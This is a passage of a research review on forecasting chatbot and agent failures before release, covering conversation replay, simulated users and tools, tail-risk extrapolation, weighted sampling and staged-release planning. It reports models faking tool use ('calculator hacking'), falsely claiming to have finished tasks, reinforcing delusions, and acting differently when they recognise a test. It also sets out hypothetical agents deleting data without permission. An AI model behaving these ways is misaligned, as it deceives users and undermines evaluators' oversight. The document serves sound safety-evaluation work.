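1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and delete everything after each one.
2. Have the new model reply, with the earlier part of the conversation as context.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
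4. Fix the grading instructions for each known kind, and use the share of replies that fail as the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, lying about tools and encouraging emotional dependence.

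The first test compared replay with the "challenging prompts" in OpenAI's system cards, which come from conversations that earlier models handled badly. In 13 cases, the real rate of a category rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

Extremist content accounts for much of that gap. No model produced any in response to the challenging prompts, so those prompts wrongly predicted no change all three times. With extremism excluded, replay was right in nine cases out of ten and the challenging prompts in seven.

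Replay can also be used to forecast how often a failure will happen. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between their test software and the live product.

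For GPT-5.4, replay did about as well overall as a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. Replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer can't know before release which categories will change. Replay is still worth running, because assuming no change can never predict a new problem.

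The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release in March 2026, then improved the method and registered new ones in April, before looking at the real rates. The pre-release forecasts beat the challenging prompts in seven of nine categories, but a difference that large could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The evidence that replay works before a release is therefore promising, but weaker than one would conclude from the 92% alone.

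### Whether the model recognises a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and OpenAI reports that it has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure it in GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
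| GPT-5.2 labels the conversation a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| The model reasons about how others oversee it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

Replayed conversations look real because everything except the last reply comes from a real conversation. Traditional tests were often recognizable as tests by their format, such as exam-style questions.

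None of those traditional tests was a long chat with a simulated user, so the table doesn't show how easily a model would recognise one. Recognising one may well be easy, since a simulated user has to write a convincing message at every turn. That would make replay's advantage largest in long tests.

### What replay can say about turn 300

Evaluators can use replay to test a new model's reply at turn 300 without waiting for a conversation to get that far, and a random sample of messages will include many late turns. But an older model wrote the 299 replies before it.

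Suppose the old model adopts a harmful persona in one reply out of 1,000 and keeps it for the rest of the conversation. The new model adopts one three times as often, and it also continues any persona it finds in the history. At turn 1, replay correctly measures a failure rate of 0.3%. By turn 101, about 10% of the recorded conversations already contain the persona, so replay gives a rate of about 10%, whereas the rate in the new model's own conversations would be about 26%.

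Replay can also make a safer new model look worse than it is, because the model inherits bad histories that it would never have produced. DelusionEval showed that including more of GPT-4o's old messages can make GPT-5.4's next reply worse.

Williams and colleagues measured the average effect of using conversation histories from an older model. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2, and then conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself. The results differed by at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. Old histories therefore seem to be a modest problem when one model replaces a similar one, but the difference could be larger between models that behave very differently, or late in long conversations.

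Two of the 20 categories are especially relevant to long use, and replay underestimated both.

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The error in the second row could be chance, because 3.1 per 100,000 is only about six cases if the forecast used about 200,000 replies. The error in the first row is too large to be chance. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected encouragement of emotional reliance to fall slightly, but the real rate more than doubled.

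The paper and its appendices break the results down by category and by week but not by conversation length, so readers can't tell whether the missed cases came late in long conversations. OpenAI could check by sorting its already graded replies by turn number, though a random sample may include too few late failures. If 1% of 200,000 replies came after turn 100, those 2,000 replies would be expected to contain less than one case of emotional reliance at GPT-5.4's average rate. To expect 20 cases, OpenAI would need to deliberately select and replay about 62,000 late turns.

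Replay grades only one new reply per conversation, but the researchers report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. This suggests that one reply is enough to estimate how often a failure occurs across all of ChatGPT's traffic.

The forecasts' overall accuracy is much weaker evidence about long conversations. Suppose 1% of replies come after turn 100, and the true risk there is three times as high as a one-reply test shows. The overall rate would then be only 2% higher than the forecast, which nobody would notice when the median forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.5. The researchers also don't say how many turns they simulated or how they produced the user's side.

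The sample also excludes users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and all Temporary Chats. People with a secret or an embarrassing problem may be more likely to choose those settings.

### Replay with public conversations

Outside evaluators can't see a developer's private conversations, but they can use public collections such as WildChat, which contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*

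Results with WildChat were less accurate than with private data but still useful. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Estimates based on WildChat also correctly identified the model with the lower failure rate in about 64% of comparisons, versus 50% by guessing.

WildChat is a poor source for testing long use because about 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. The errors were about 37 times as large for six categories related to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task, as for the rest. Sheahan and Carroll call for public datasets with long conversations, tool use and several sessions per person. Until those exist, outsiders will have few conversations long enough to replay turn 300.

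### Replay with simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a conversation because the agent acts on files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's staff.

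The simulated tools became much more realistic when the researchers gave the second model the original run, a copy of the code as it had been at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They showed another model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the second model lacked these resources and 49.5% when the second model had them, which is almost the 50% expected from guessing.

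The limit of one new turn matters less for agents, because a replay of a single turn can cover hundreds of actions over many hours. But the original run is less useful when the new model takes a different path. If the old agent stopped after 20 minutes and the new one continues for ten hours, there is no recording to copy for most of the new run, and persistent agents like this are the most likely to need the test.

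### Two studies with simulated users

Testers need a simulated user to see how a conversation develops when both sides can react. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used the open model Kimi K2 to play a person drawn to conspiracies, grand theories or delusions. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Half went through the API, which most researchers use, and half through the ChatGPT website, where research assistants pasted in every message.

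GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two and was slightly worse on the website. Testing through the API can therefore make a chatbot look more or less dangerous than it is for ordinary users. Transluce's results for older models came from the API, so they may be skewed in either direction too.

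Timing within the conversation mattered too. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so most around turn 4 and less and less after that, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on and peaked near the end. An average over the conversation would have hidden this difference, and a five-turn test would have favoured GPT-4o.

Results can also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour through the API. In October, under the same model name, the ratio was roughly reversed. A test that takes two months may therefore describe a version that is no longer in use.

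The audit was small, with 14 conversations for each model and route. If none of the 14 had shown a particular failure, the true rate could still have been as high as 19%. The researchers used temporary chats without memory, so they didn't test repeated use. The simulated user could also behave implausibly. In one conversation, it apparently kept typing while it called a crisis line, rode in an ambulance and arrived at hospital.

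*AI Psychosis* used simulated users on a larger scale, with about 3,500 conversations. The simulated users were based on 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in Reddit communities about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations. GPT-5-nano read five posts by each person and then wrote that person's side of a conversation with a chatbot. The paper gives the length as 34 turns, but its sample conversations have 17 messages from each side, so they are shorter than the Princeton ones.

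A classifier scored each user message from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. In conversations with GPT-5, the score rose by an average of 0.021 per turn, but it fell slightly for a comparison group from communities about subjects such as cooking and physics. In a check with one smaller model, the score also rose in conversations of 20 and 50 turns (by the paper's count), and it rose fastest in the longest conversations.

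The study shows what happened to GPT-5-nano's messages, but the same may not happen to a person. The researchers confirmed that the simulated users wrote somewhat like the people they imitated, but not that they reacted to a chatbot the same way. The researchers describe the conversations as stress tests rather than faithful copies of real ones.

Its results also depend on the analysis. The rise with GPT-5 appeared when the researchers matched the two groups on writing style and activity, but disappeared without matching (−0.001 per turn). This is odd, because matching should mainly change the comparison group, and the matched analysis kept all 1,166 people. The repair described earlier, which gave the chatbot the user's score, provides better evidence. It turned the rise into a fall, so the chatbot's replies do seem to affect where a simulated conversation goes.

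### How closely simulated users match real ones

Simulated users tend to be easier to talk to than people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations that averaged seven turns. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while simulators based on general-purpose models wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users revealed more about themselves and gave more positive feedback.

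Simulated users can make a model look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same customer-service tests. The simulators were so cooperative that agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

How a simulated user responds when the chatbot agrees or disagrees matters more in tests of delusions. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) cut off real conversations just after the chatbot had challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

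The simulator, Luna, reacted largely to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a claim that a grader judged false, Luna disputed it 58.1% of the time, while real users disputed it 12.2% of the time. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever really falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

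A simulated user like this could end a delusional spiral that a real person would continue, so the chatbot would pass a test it should have failed. Telling Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 responded to agreement and disagreement more like people do, but pushed back far too often. Sonnet did so after 50% of challenges, compared with 21% for real users in the same conversations.

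Small differences in each reply may add up over a conversation. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four models, and GPT-4o then simulated each person in the same experiment. The models' replies tended to become more flattering after a real person became more flattering, but less flattering after a simulated person did. The simulation therefore failed to reproduce part of the feedback loop that Mehta and colleagues found in the logs of people with delusions. Simulated users were also most alike when they talked about emotional wellbeing, the subject on which real people differed most.

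GPT-4o is an old model, and newer simulators may do better, but the available checks cover only short conversations. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) tested a model trained specifically to write like a user. That model came closest to real people, but a large gap remained, and the comparison included only conversations of up to six turns. None of these studies reports how realistic a simulator is after 50 turns.

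Many simulated tests also stop early. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) allows at most six turns. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, simulated conversations had a median of six user messages, compared with three in real ones. But the software stopped them at eight, so the simulation missed the longest real conversations, including the one in 20 that had ten or more.

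Raising the limit would create another problem, because simulated users seldom leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that in a widely used test of agents, the simulated user can't give up on the task. In real use, the people still talking at turn 300 chose to stay, and they may like what the chatbot is telling them. A simulation that keeps everyone until turn 300 measures the risk for a different group.

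Evaluators can check for these faults before relying on a simulator. They could repeat Huang's comparison at turn 100 by giving the simulator a real conversation up to that point and comparing its next message with the one the person wrote. They could also run the simulator against the current model and see whether failures appear at the same turns and rates as in real logs. If they don't, evaluators have little reason to trust the simulator's predictions for the new model.

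### What each method can detect

Combining the two methods would cover some of their gaps. A tester could start from a real conversation at turn 300 and have a simulated user continue it for ten more turns, which would show whether the new model recovers from a bad history or makes it worse. The last two columns of the table differ because a simulated user can take part in a feedback loop but can't become lonely or lose sleep. The table includes a trial with volunteers for comparison, although it requires the waiting that the other methods avoid.

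| Method | Rare failures | Failures late in a session | Feedback between user and model | Harm to a person over weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompts, one reply each | Only kinds the testers thought of, with no real-world rate | No | No | No |
| Replay of recent private conversations | Down to about 1 in 200,000 replies | Yes, with enough late turns, but after the old model's replies | No | No |
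| Replay of public conversations | Down to about 3 in 100,000 replies, with 100,000 conversations | Rarely, because few are long | No | No |
| Replay of agent runs with simulated tools | Depends on the number of runs | Yes, within one long turn, but less reliably once the agent leaves the recorded path | No | No |
| Simulated users through the API | Only with many varied scenarios, and with no real-world rate | Yes, up to the length of the test | Partly, because simulated users react differently from people | No |
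| Simulated users on the consumer website, by hand | No, because there are too few conversations | Yes, up to the length of the test | Partly, for the same reason | No |
| Trial with volunteers | No, unless it is very large | Only if participants have long sessions | Yes | Yes, up to the length of the trial |

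## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A replay of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. By the rule of three, ruling out such a failure directly would take 30 million independent conversations. A developer can still estimate the risk from a much smaller sample, either by measuring how close the model came to failing and extrapolating, or by sampling dangerous cases more often than they occur and correcting for the oversampling.

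### Measuring near misses

A chatbot's replies are partly random, so the same query may get 999 safe replies and then a harmful one. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a reply to it shows a particular failure. A test with one reply per query seldom distinguishes an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 from zero.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

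*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to forecast failures from each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the failure. Much of the risk after release comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. A large deployment will include riskier queries than any in the test, so the method forecasts the highest probabilities among deployment queries.

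### Extending a line from the test to the deployment

The method has five steps:

1. Send each of *m* test queries to the model many times. The share of replies that fail is an estimate of the query's elicitation probability, *p*.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Rank the scores. For the *i*-th highest, estimate the share of all queries that score at least as high, *S*, as *i*/(*m* + 1).
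4. Fit a straight line through the ten highest scores: ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*.
5. For a deployment of *n* queries, set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score:

*ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

The forecast for the riskiest query is then *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*(*n*))). (Jones and colleagues print a minus sign before *b* in the formula for *ψ*(*n*), but the line above it in their paper implies a plus.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. For many kinds of data, the highest values in large samples tend towards a Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the logarithm of *S* falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this pattern in elicitation scores but don't prove it.

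Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 0.1% (a score of −1.93), and the tenth riskiest 0.01% (a score of −2.22). If the ten scores lie on a straight line, *a* is about −8.0 and *b* about −22.4. For 100,000 queries, ln *n* is 11.5, so the forecast score is −1.36, which is a probability of about 2%.

| Queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Basis |
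|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Tenth-highest score in the test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Highest score in the test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | Forecast |

A test with one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would very likely have shown no failures. Yet a deployment of a million queries is forecast to include one on which the model fails about once in every 20 attempts.

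A developer can also use the line to estimate what share of queries have an elicitation probability above a given level. In the example, about 1 query in 100,000 is above 2%. The developer can then combine the forecast probabilities to estimate the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment, which can be high even if no single query is likely to cause one.

The method reduces the number of queries a developer needs, but not necessarily the number of replies. Measuring a probability of 0.01% by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of replies. Doing this for all 1,000 queries would take tens of millions, far more than the 100,000 replies needed to run every query in the forecast once. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that look safe. In most of their experiments, they avoided repeated sampling by choosing one specific harmful sentence and calculating its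 probability directly, which takes a single pass through the model. This takes little computation, but it leaves out replies that give the same information in other words.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used queries designed to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances from Claude models released in 2024. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a wider set of tests, with 100 to 1,000 test queries and 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. The forecast was too low 34% of the time.

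They compared the method with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives their average errors, converted from a logarithmic scale to factors.

| What they forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a given elicitation probability | 6 | 4,500 |
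| Chance of at least one failure | 19 | 330 |

The log-normal forecast does worse because the mean and spread of all the scores mostly describe ordinary queries, which have little to do with the riskiest ones. A bell curve's tail also thins out faster and faster, so the forecast is too low if the real tail thins at a steadier rate. The forecast underestimated the riskiest query 72% of the time. When the test grew from 100 queries to 1,000, the log-normal forecast's error for the share of risky queries increased, while the straight-line forecast's error shrank slightly.

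An average error of 47-fold seems hard to reconcile with 72% of forecasts being within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Errors that large may matter less than they seem to, because many of the probabilities were tiny. A developer would probably make the same decision whether the risk was one in a billion or one in a trillion.

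A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies to each query and counted a reply as harmful if it contained a key piece of the dangerous information. Their forecasts for the riskiest query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In some cases, no test query got a harmful reply more than half the time, but a deployment query did. The forecast correctly predicted this in 75% of those cases.

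None of these forecasts covered a deployment more than about 1,000 times the size of the test. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion would mean extrapolating a thousand times further than these experiments did.

### Later tests

The best evidence against relying on the method comes from Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, and defined the risk as the chance that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven open models they tested, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

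Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to several sources. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only 34% of the time. If the real tail curves instead of following a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of query that the test lacks, the forecast will be too low. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about a given substance from the same instructions, so their queries were probably more alike than real prompts are.

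Angell and colleagues had better results with the same branch of statistics. They took 309 harmful requests, had another model reword each one 25 times, and used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the risk in the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups and the second group was little more than twice the size of the first.

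A small change in a query's wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance for the riskiest rewording of that request.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest risks become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of about three. They warn that this training might lower the model's risk scores without making it safer, so developers should check the model with measurements not used in the training.

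### Why short sessions can't forecast long ones

The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not test what happens when it fails. A developer who tests only first messages can forecast the riskiest of a billion first messages, but not the risk at turn 300, because the forecast extrapolates to more queries, not to longer conversations.

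Including a few long conversations in the test isn't enough. If 1 in 1,000 conversations runs past 300 turns, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one of them. The ten highest scores would come almost entirely from short conversations, so the line fitted to them would describe short conversations.

Small differences between the test and real use can cause large forecast errors. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, two distributions of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have enormously different worst cases. In one experiment, they took the test prompts only from the mildest of several kinds of attack, and the squared forecast error rose about 4.5-fold.

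To forecast failures in long conversations, a developer would have to treat each conversation history, up to the user's latest message, as a query. The new model would write the next reply to each history many times. The developer would choose histories by length and fit a separate line for each length group.

Suppose a product has 100 million conversations a day, and 100,000 of them reach turn 300. The developer takes 1,000 histories that reach turn 300, each from a different user, and samples the next reply to each one many times. Forecasting the riskiest of a day's 100,000 long conversations at that turn means extending the line by a factor of 100, which Jones and colleagues have tested. Forecasting from 1,000 random conversations to all 100 million would mean extending it by a factor of 100,000, which is beyond the range they tested. Grouping conversations by length therefore shortens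 the extrapolation and also makes the sample relevant.

The histories need to come from different users because the line depends on only ten points. If one person in a crisis supplied six of them, the line would mostly describe that person.

At least ten histories also have to produce a failure, or there will be too few scores to fit the line. With 100 replies to each history, an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will usually be estimated as zero. Jones and colleagues had this problem with some substances and increased the number of replies from 100 to 500. The method therefore suits only failures that show up when a model answers the same message hundreds of times.

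This design covers one reply per conversation, after a history that an older model helped write. To forecast whether a whole conversation will go wrong, a developer could run the new model with a simulated user many times from each opening message. Running 1,000 openings 100 times each, with 300 turns per run, would take 30 million turns. The result would also depend on how realistic the simulated user was.

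Nobody appears to have published either kind of forecast for long conversations. The closest work deals with much shorter ones. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) predicts risk up to five turns ahead within a single conversation, and treats eight-turn conversations as long. Its average error was 0.17 for forecasts one turn ahead and 0.43 for forecasts five turns ahead. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to guarantee a minimum level of safety over a whole conversation. It notes that multiplying the guarantees for each turn soon produces a weak guarantee for the conversation.

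This method can't forecast harm that develops in a person over weeks. Estimating an elicitation probability requires many attempts from the same starting point, and researchers can't put one person through the same three months 100 times.

### Sampling dangerous cases more often

The other approach, weighted sampling (statisticians call it importance sampling), doesn't rely on a straight line. The evaluator draws cases from a distribution *Q* that contains more failures than real use, *P*, and then gives each case a weight to correct for this:

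estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × sum of *f*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

Here *N* is the number of cases, and *f*(*x*) is 1 if case *x* fails and 0 if it doesn't. Stratified sampling by length works the same way. Suppose again that 1 in 1,000 conversations passes turn 300, but the evaluator makes half of a 600-conversation sample that long. Each long conversation gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If three of the 300 long conversations fail and none of the short ones do, the estimated failure rate is 3 × 0.002/600, or 1 in 100,000.

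An evaluator who doesn't know where the failures are can use a program to search for them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, did this with school maths problems whose names and numbers they could vary. The failures clustered tightly. In one problem, 82% of an open model's errors came from versions with the fraction 2/7. The program gradually shifted the sample towards such versions, and in the best case it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to estimate the failure rate equally precisely. The savings they report on other problems were all below 20-fold, and some were close to zero.

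Weighted sampling can also apply to a model's replies. Angell and colleagues used a steering vector to make an unsafe version of each model, sampled replies from a mixture of the normal and unsafe versions, and weighted each reply by how likely the normal model was to give it. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, and usually needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than with ordinary sampling. This could greatly reduce the computation needed to measure the elicitation probabilities in Jones and colleagues' method, but only for someone with access to the model's internals.

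The formula works only if *Q* can produce every kind of failure that happens in real use. If the sample has no conversations longer than 300 turns, the estimate leaves out failures that happen after that point, and a model that fails only then gets the same estimate as a safe model.

Kim and colleagues reduce this danger by always drawing part of the sample from *P*. This formally satisfies the condition but may not help much in practice. If 1,000 of 10,000 conversations come from ordinary use and the rest are short, the sample will contain about one long conversation. If 1% of long conversations fail, the evaluator has about a 1% chance of seeing such a failure.

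The search also needs a first failure to learn from. When Kim and colleagues' program found none, it kept sampling at random, and they could report only an upper limit like the one from the rule of three. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) notes that searches for inputs that trigger the rarest outputs often find nothing and return an estimate of zero. Searching the model's internal activity instead produced fewer estimates of zero, but Parulekar and Liu tested this only on very small models.

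Long conversations make the weights unstable. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but leave testing it to future work. The formula multiplies the weights for all the turns. If the unsafe version makes each reply just 5% more likely than the normal model does, a 300-turn conversation gets a weight of about 1 in 2.3 million. Other conversations could get very large weights, and a handful of them would then determine the estimate. Steering the model for only a few turns would limit the problem if the evaluator knows which turns matter.

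Estimating a rare failure's rate in stages avoids one large extrapolation. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often models write extremely long replies. Their program keeps the prompts with the longest replies, tries variations on them, and repeats the process. It then multiplies the shares that pass each stage, so if a tenth pass each of three stages, the estimated rate is 1 in 1,000. The program needed as few as 200 replies and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their internals. Because it generates its prompts mathematically, the results can help compare models but don't estimate how often people will see the problem.

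The same idea could be adapted to long conversations. An evaluator could run 1,000 simulated conversations to turn 50, keep the 100 that have moved furthest towards a failure, and continue each of them ten times with different random choices. Repeating this every 50 turns would concentrate the work on conversations that are going wrong, while the evaluator keeps track of how rare they are. This would work only if conversations that fail at turn 300 already look worse than average at turn 50, because otherwise the evaluator would drop most of them at the first stage.

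## Choosing how much to test before release and what to leave to a staged release

No single method detects every failure, and a developer can't wait for all the evidence before releasing a model. The developer needs a separate plan for each serious failure that sets out what it must learn before anyone uses the model and what it can learn later from a release to a limited group of users.

### Making a plan in seven steps

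1. Name the failure and how bad it is. Graders can't count "unsafe behaviour in long conversations", but they can count replies that encourage a user to act on a delusion.
2. Set the highest tolerable rate.
3. Estimate how much use comes before the failure, in turns, weeks or hours of running.
4. Choose what to count: users, sessions or runs.
5. Calculate how many the test needs, allowing for drop-out, repeated sessions from the same people and grading mistakes.
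6. Choose a method that can detect the failure.
7. Write down what will remain unknown.

The second step is a judgement about harm, but arithmetic can help. A developer can calculate the highest failure rate it can tolerate by dividing the number of failures it would accept by the number of sessions that will take place before it can notice the problem and withdraw the model. Suppose it would accept ten failures and needs a week to react. At 10 million sessions a week, the highest tolerable rate is 1 in 1 million, and the developer needs 3 million test sessions without a failure to rule out a higher rate. If a limited release allows only 10,000 sessions a week, the tolerable rate is 1 in 1,000, and 3,000 test sessions without a failure are enough to begin. Staged release reduces the testing needed beforehand because a mistake reaches fewer people.

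Developers should set this rate before they see any results. Those that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to justify their criteria for acceptable risk and to include a safety margin that reflects uncertainties such as how accurate similar past assessments were. If a developer's earlier forecasts were often too low by a factor of three, it could divide its tolerable rate by three, which would triple the number of sessions needed.

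### Three worked plans

All the rates and costs in these plans are invented for illustration.

| | General assistant | Companion chatbot | Multi-day agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Encourages a user to act on a delusion | Makes users' depression markedly worse | Deletes data without permission |
| Highest tolerable rate | 1 in 10,000 conversations that pass turn 300 | An increase from 5% to 7% of users in six months | 1 in 100 runs in a limited release, 1 in 1,000 in a full one |
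| Use before the failure | 300 turns | Up to six months | Up to three days |
| What to count | Long conversations, each from a different user | Users | Runs, each on a different task |
| Number | 37,500 | About 4,000 starters in each of two groups | 300 before release, then 2,700 in a limited release |
| Method | Replay, continued by a simulated user | Randomised trial | Test runs, then monitored use |
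| Still unknown | How people would react to the new model | Effects on children, and after six months | Failures in runs longer than three days |

The general assistant has 100 million conversations a day, of which 100,000 pass turn 300. Its developer would accept at most ten failures a day in those long conversations, so the highest tolerable failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Ruling out a higher rate takes 30,000 independent conversations, or 37,500 if the grader catches only 80% of failures. Continuing each recorded conversation for ten turns with a simulated user requires 375,000 new replies. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would flag about 38 of them, few enough for people to read.

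A model can fail this test even if its true failure rate is well below the limit. If the test allows no failures, a model has a 90% chance of passing only if its true rate is at most about 1/28 of the limit. If the developer decides in advance to allow two failures, the test needs about 79,000 conversations, but a model with a failure rate one-sixth of the limit would pass 90% of the time. A larger test can therefore save a developer from retraining a model that was already good enough.

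The test of the companion chatbot needs a comparison group. Suppose 5% of comparable non-users get markedly worse in six months and the developer wants to detect an increase to 7%. About 2,200 people must finish in each group, by the earlier formula. If 9% leave every four weeks, about 4,000 must start in each group. The developer could assign one group to a waiting list, but some of those people may use a competitor's chatbot, which would make any harm harder to detect.

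If the first month of the trial shows no problems, the developer could release the chatbot to a limited group while the trial continues, much as a drug company can apply for approval before its one-year data are ready. New versions will probably come out during the six months, so the trial should compare people given the chatbot, including its updates, with people not given it, and record which version each person used.

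The agent's customers start 10,000 three-day runs a week. If its developer would accept ten unrecoverable deletions a week, the failure rate can be at most 1 in 1,000 runs. At the prices assumed earlier, the 3,000 test runs needed to check this would cost $3 million and take 90 days. But if the developer keeps a copy of everything the agent can delete, most failures become repairable, and it might accept 1 in 100 during a limited release. It would then need 300 test runs, at a tenth of the cost and time.

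If none of those runs fails, the developer could allow 900 customer runs a week for three weeks, bringing the total to 3,000. It can count the test and customer runs together only if the model stays the same and customers' tasks resemble the test tasks. At a 1% failure rate, customers would see about 27 deletions, so the developer needs working backups.

### When to ask for more exposure, or less

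The exceptions in the FDA's text of ICH E1 have close counterparts for AI models.

| Reason to depart from the drug standard | Counterpart for an AI model | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| A related drug caused late harm | An earlier version had the failure, or the new one has a feature that could cause it, such as memory | More long sessions or longer follow-up |
| Regulators need the rate of a known danger | A worrying transcript turned up in early testing | Enough cases to estimate a rate |
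| The benefit is small or uncertain | A companion is only for entertainment, or the only evidence of benefit is that people keep using it | A lower tolerable rate |
| The harm is already common | Loneliness or depression | A comparison group |
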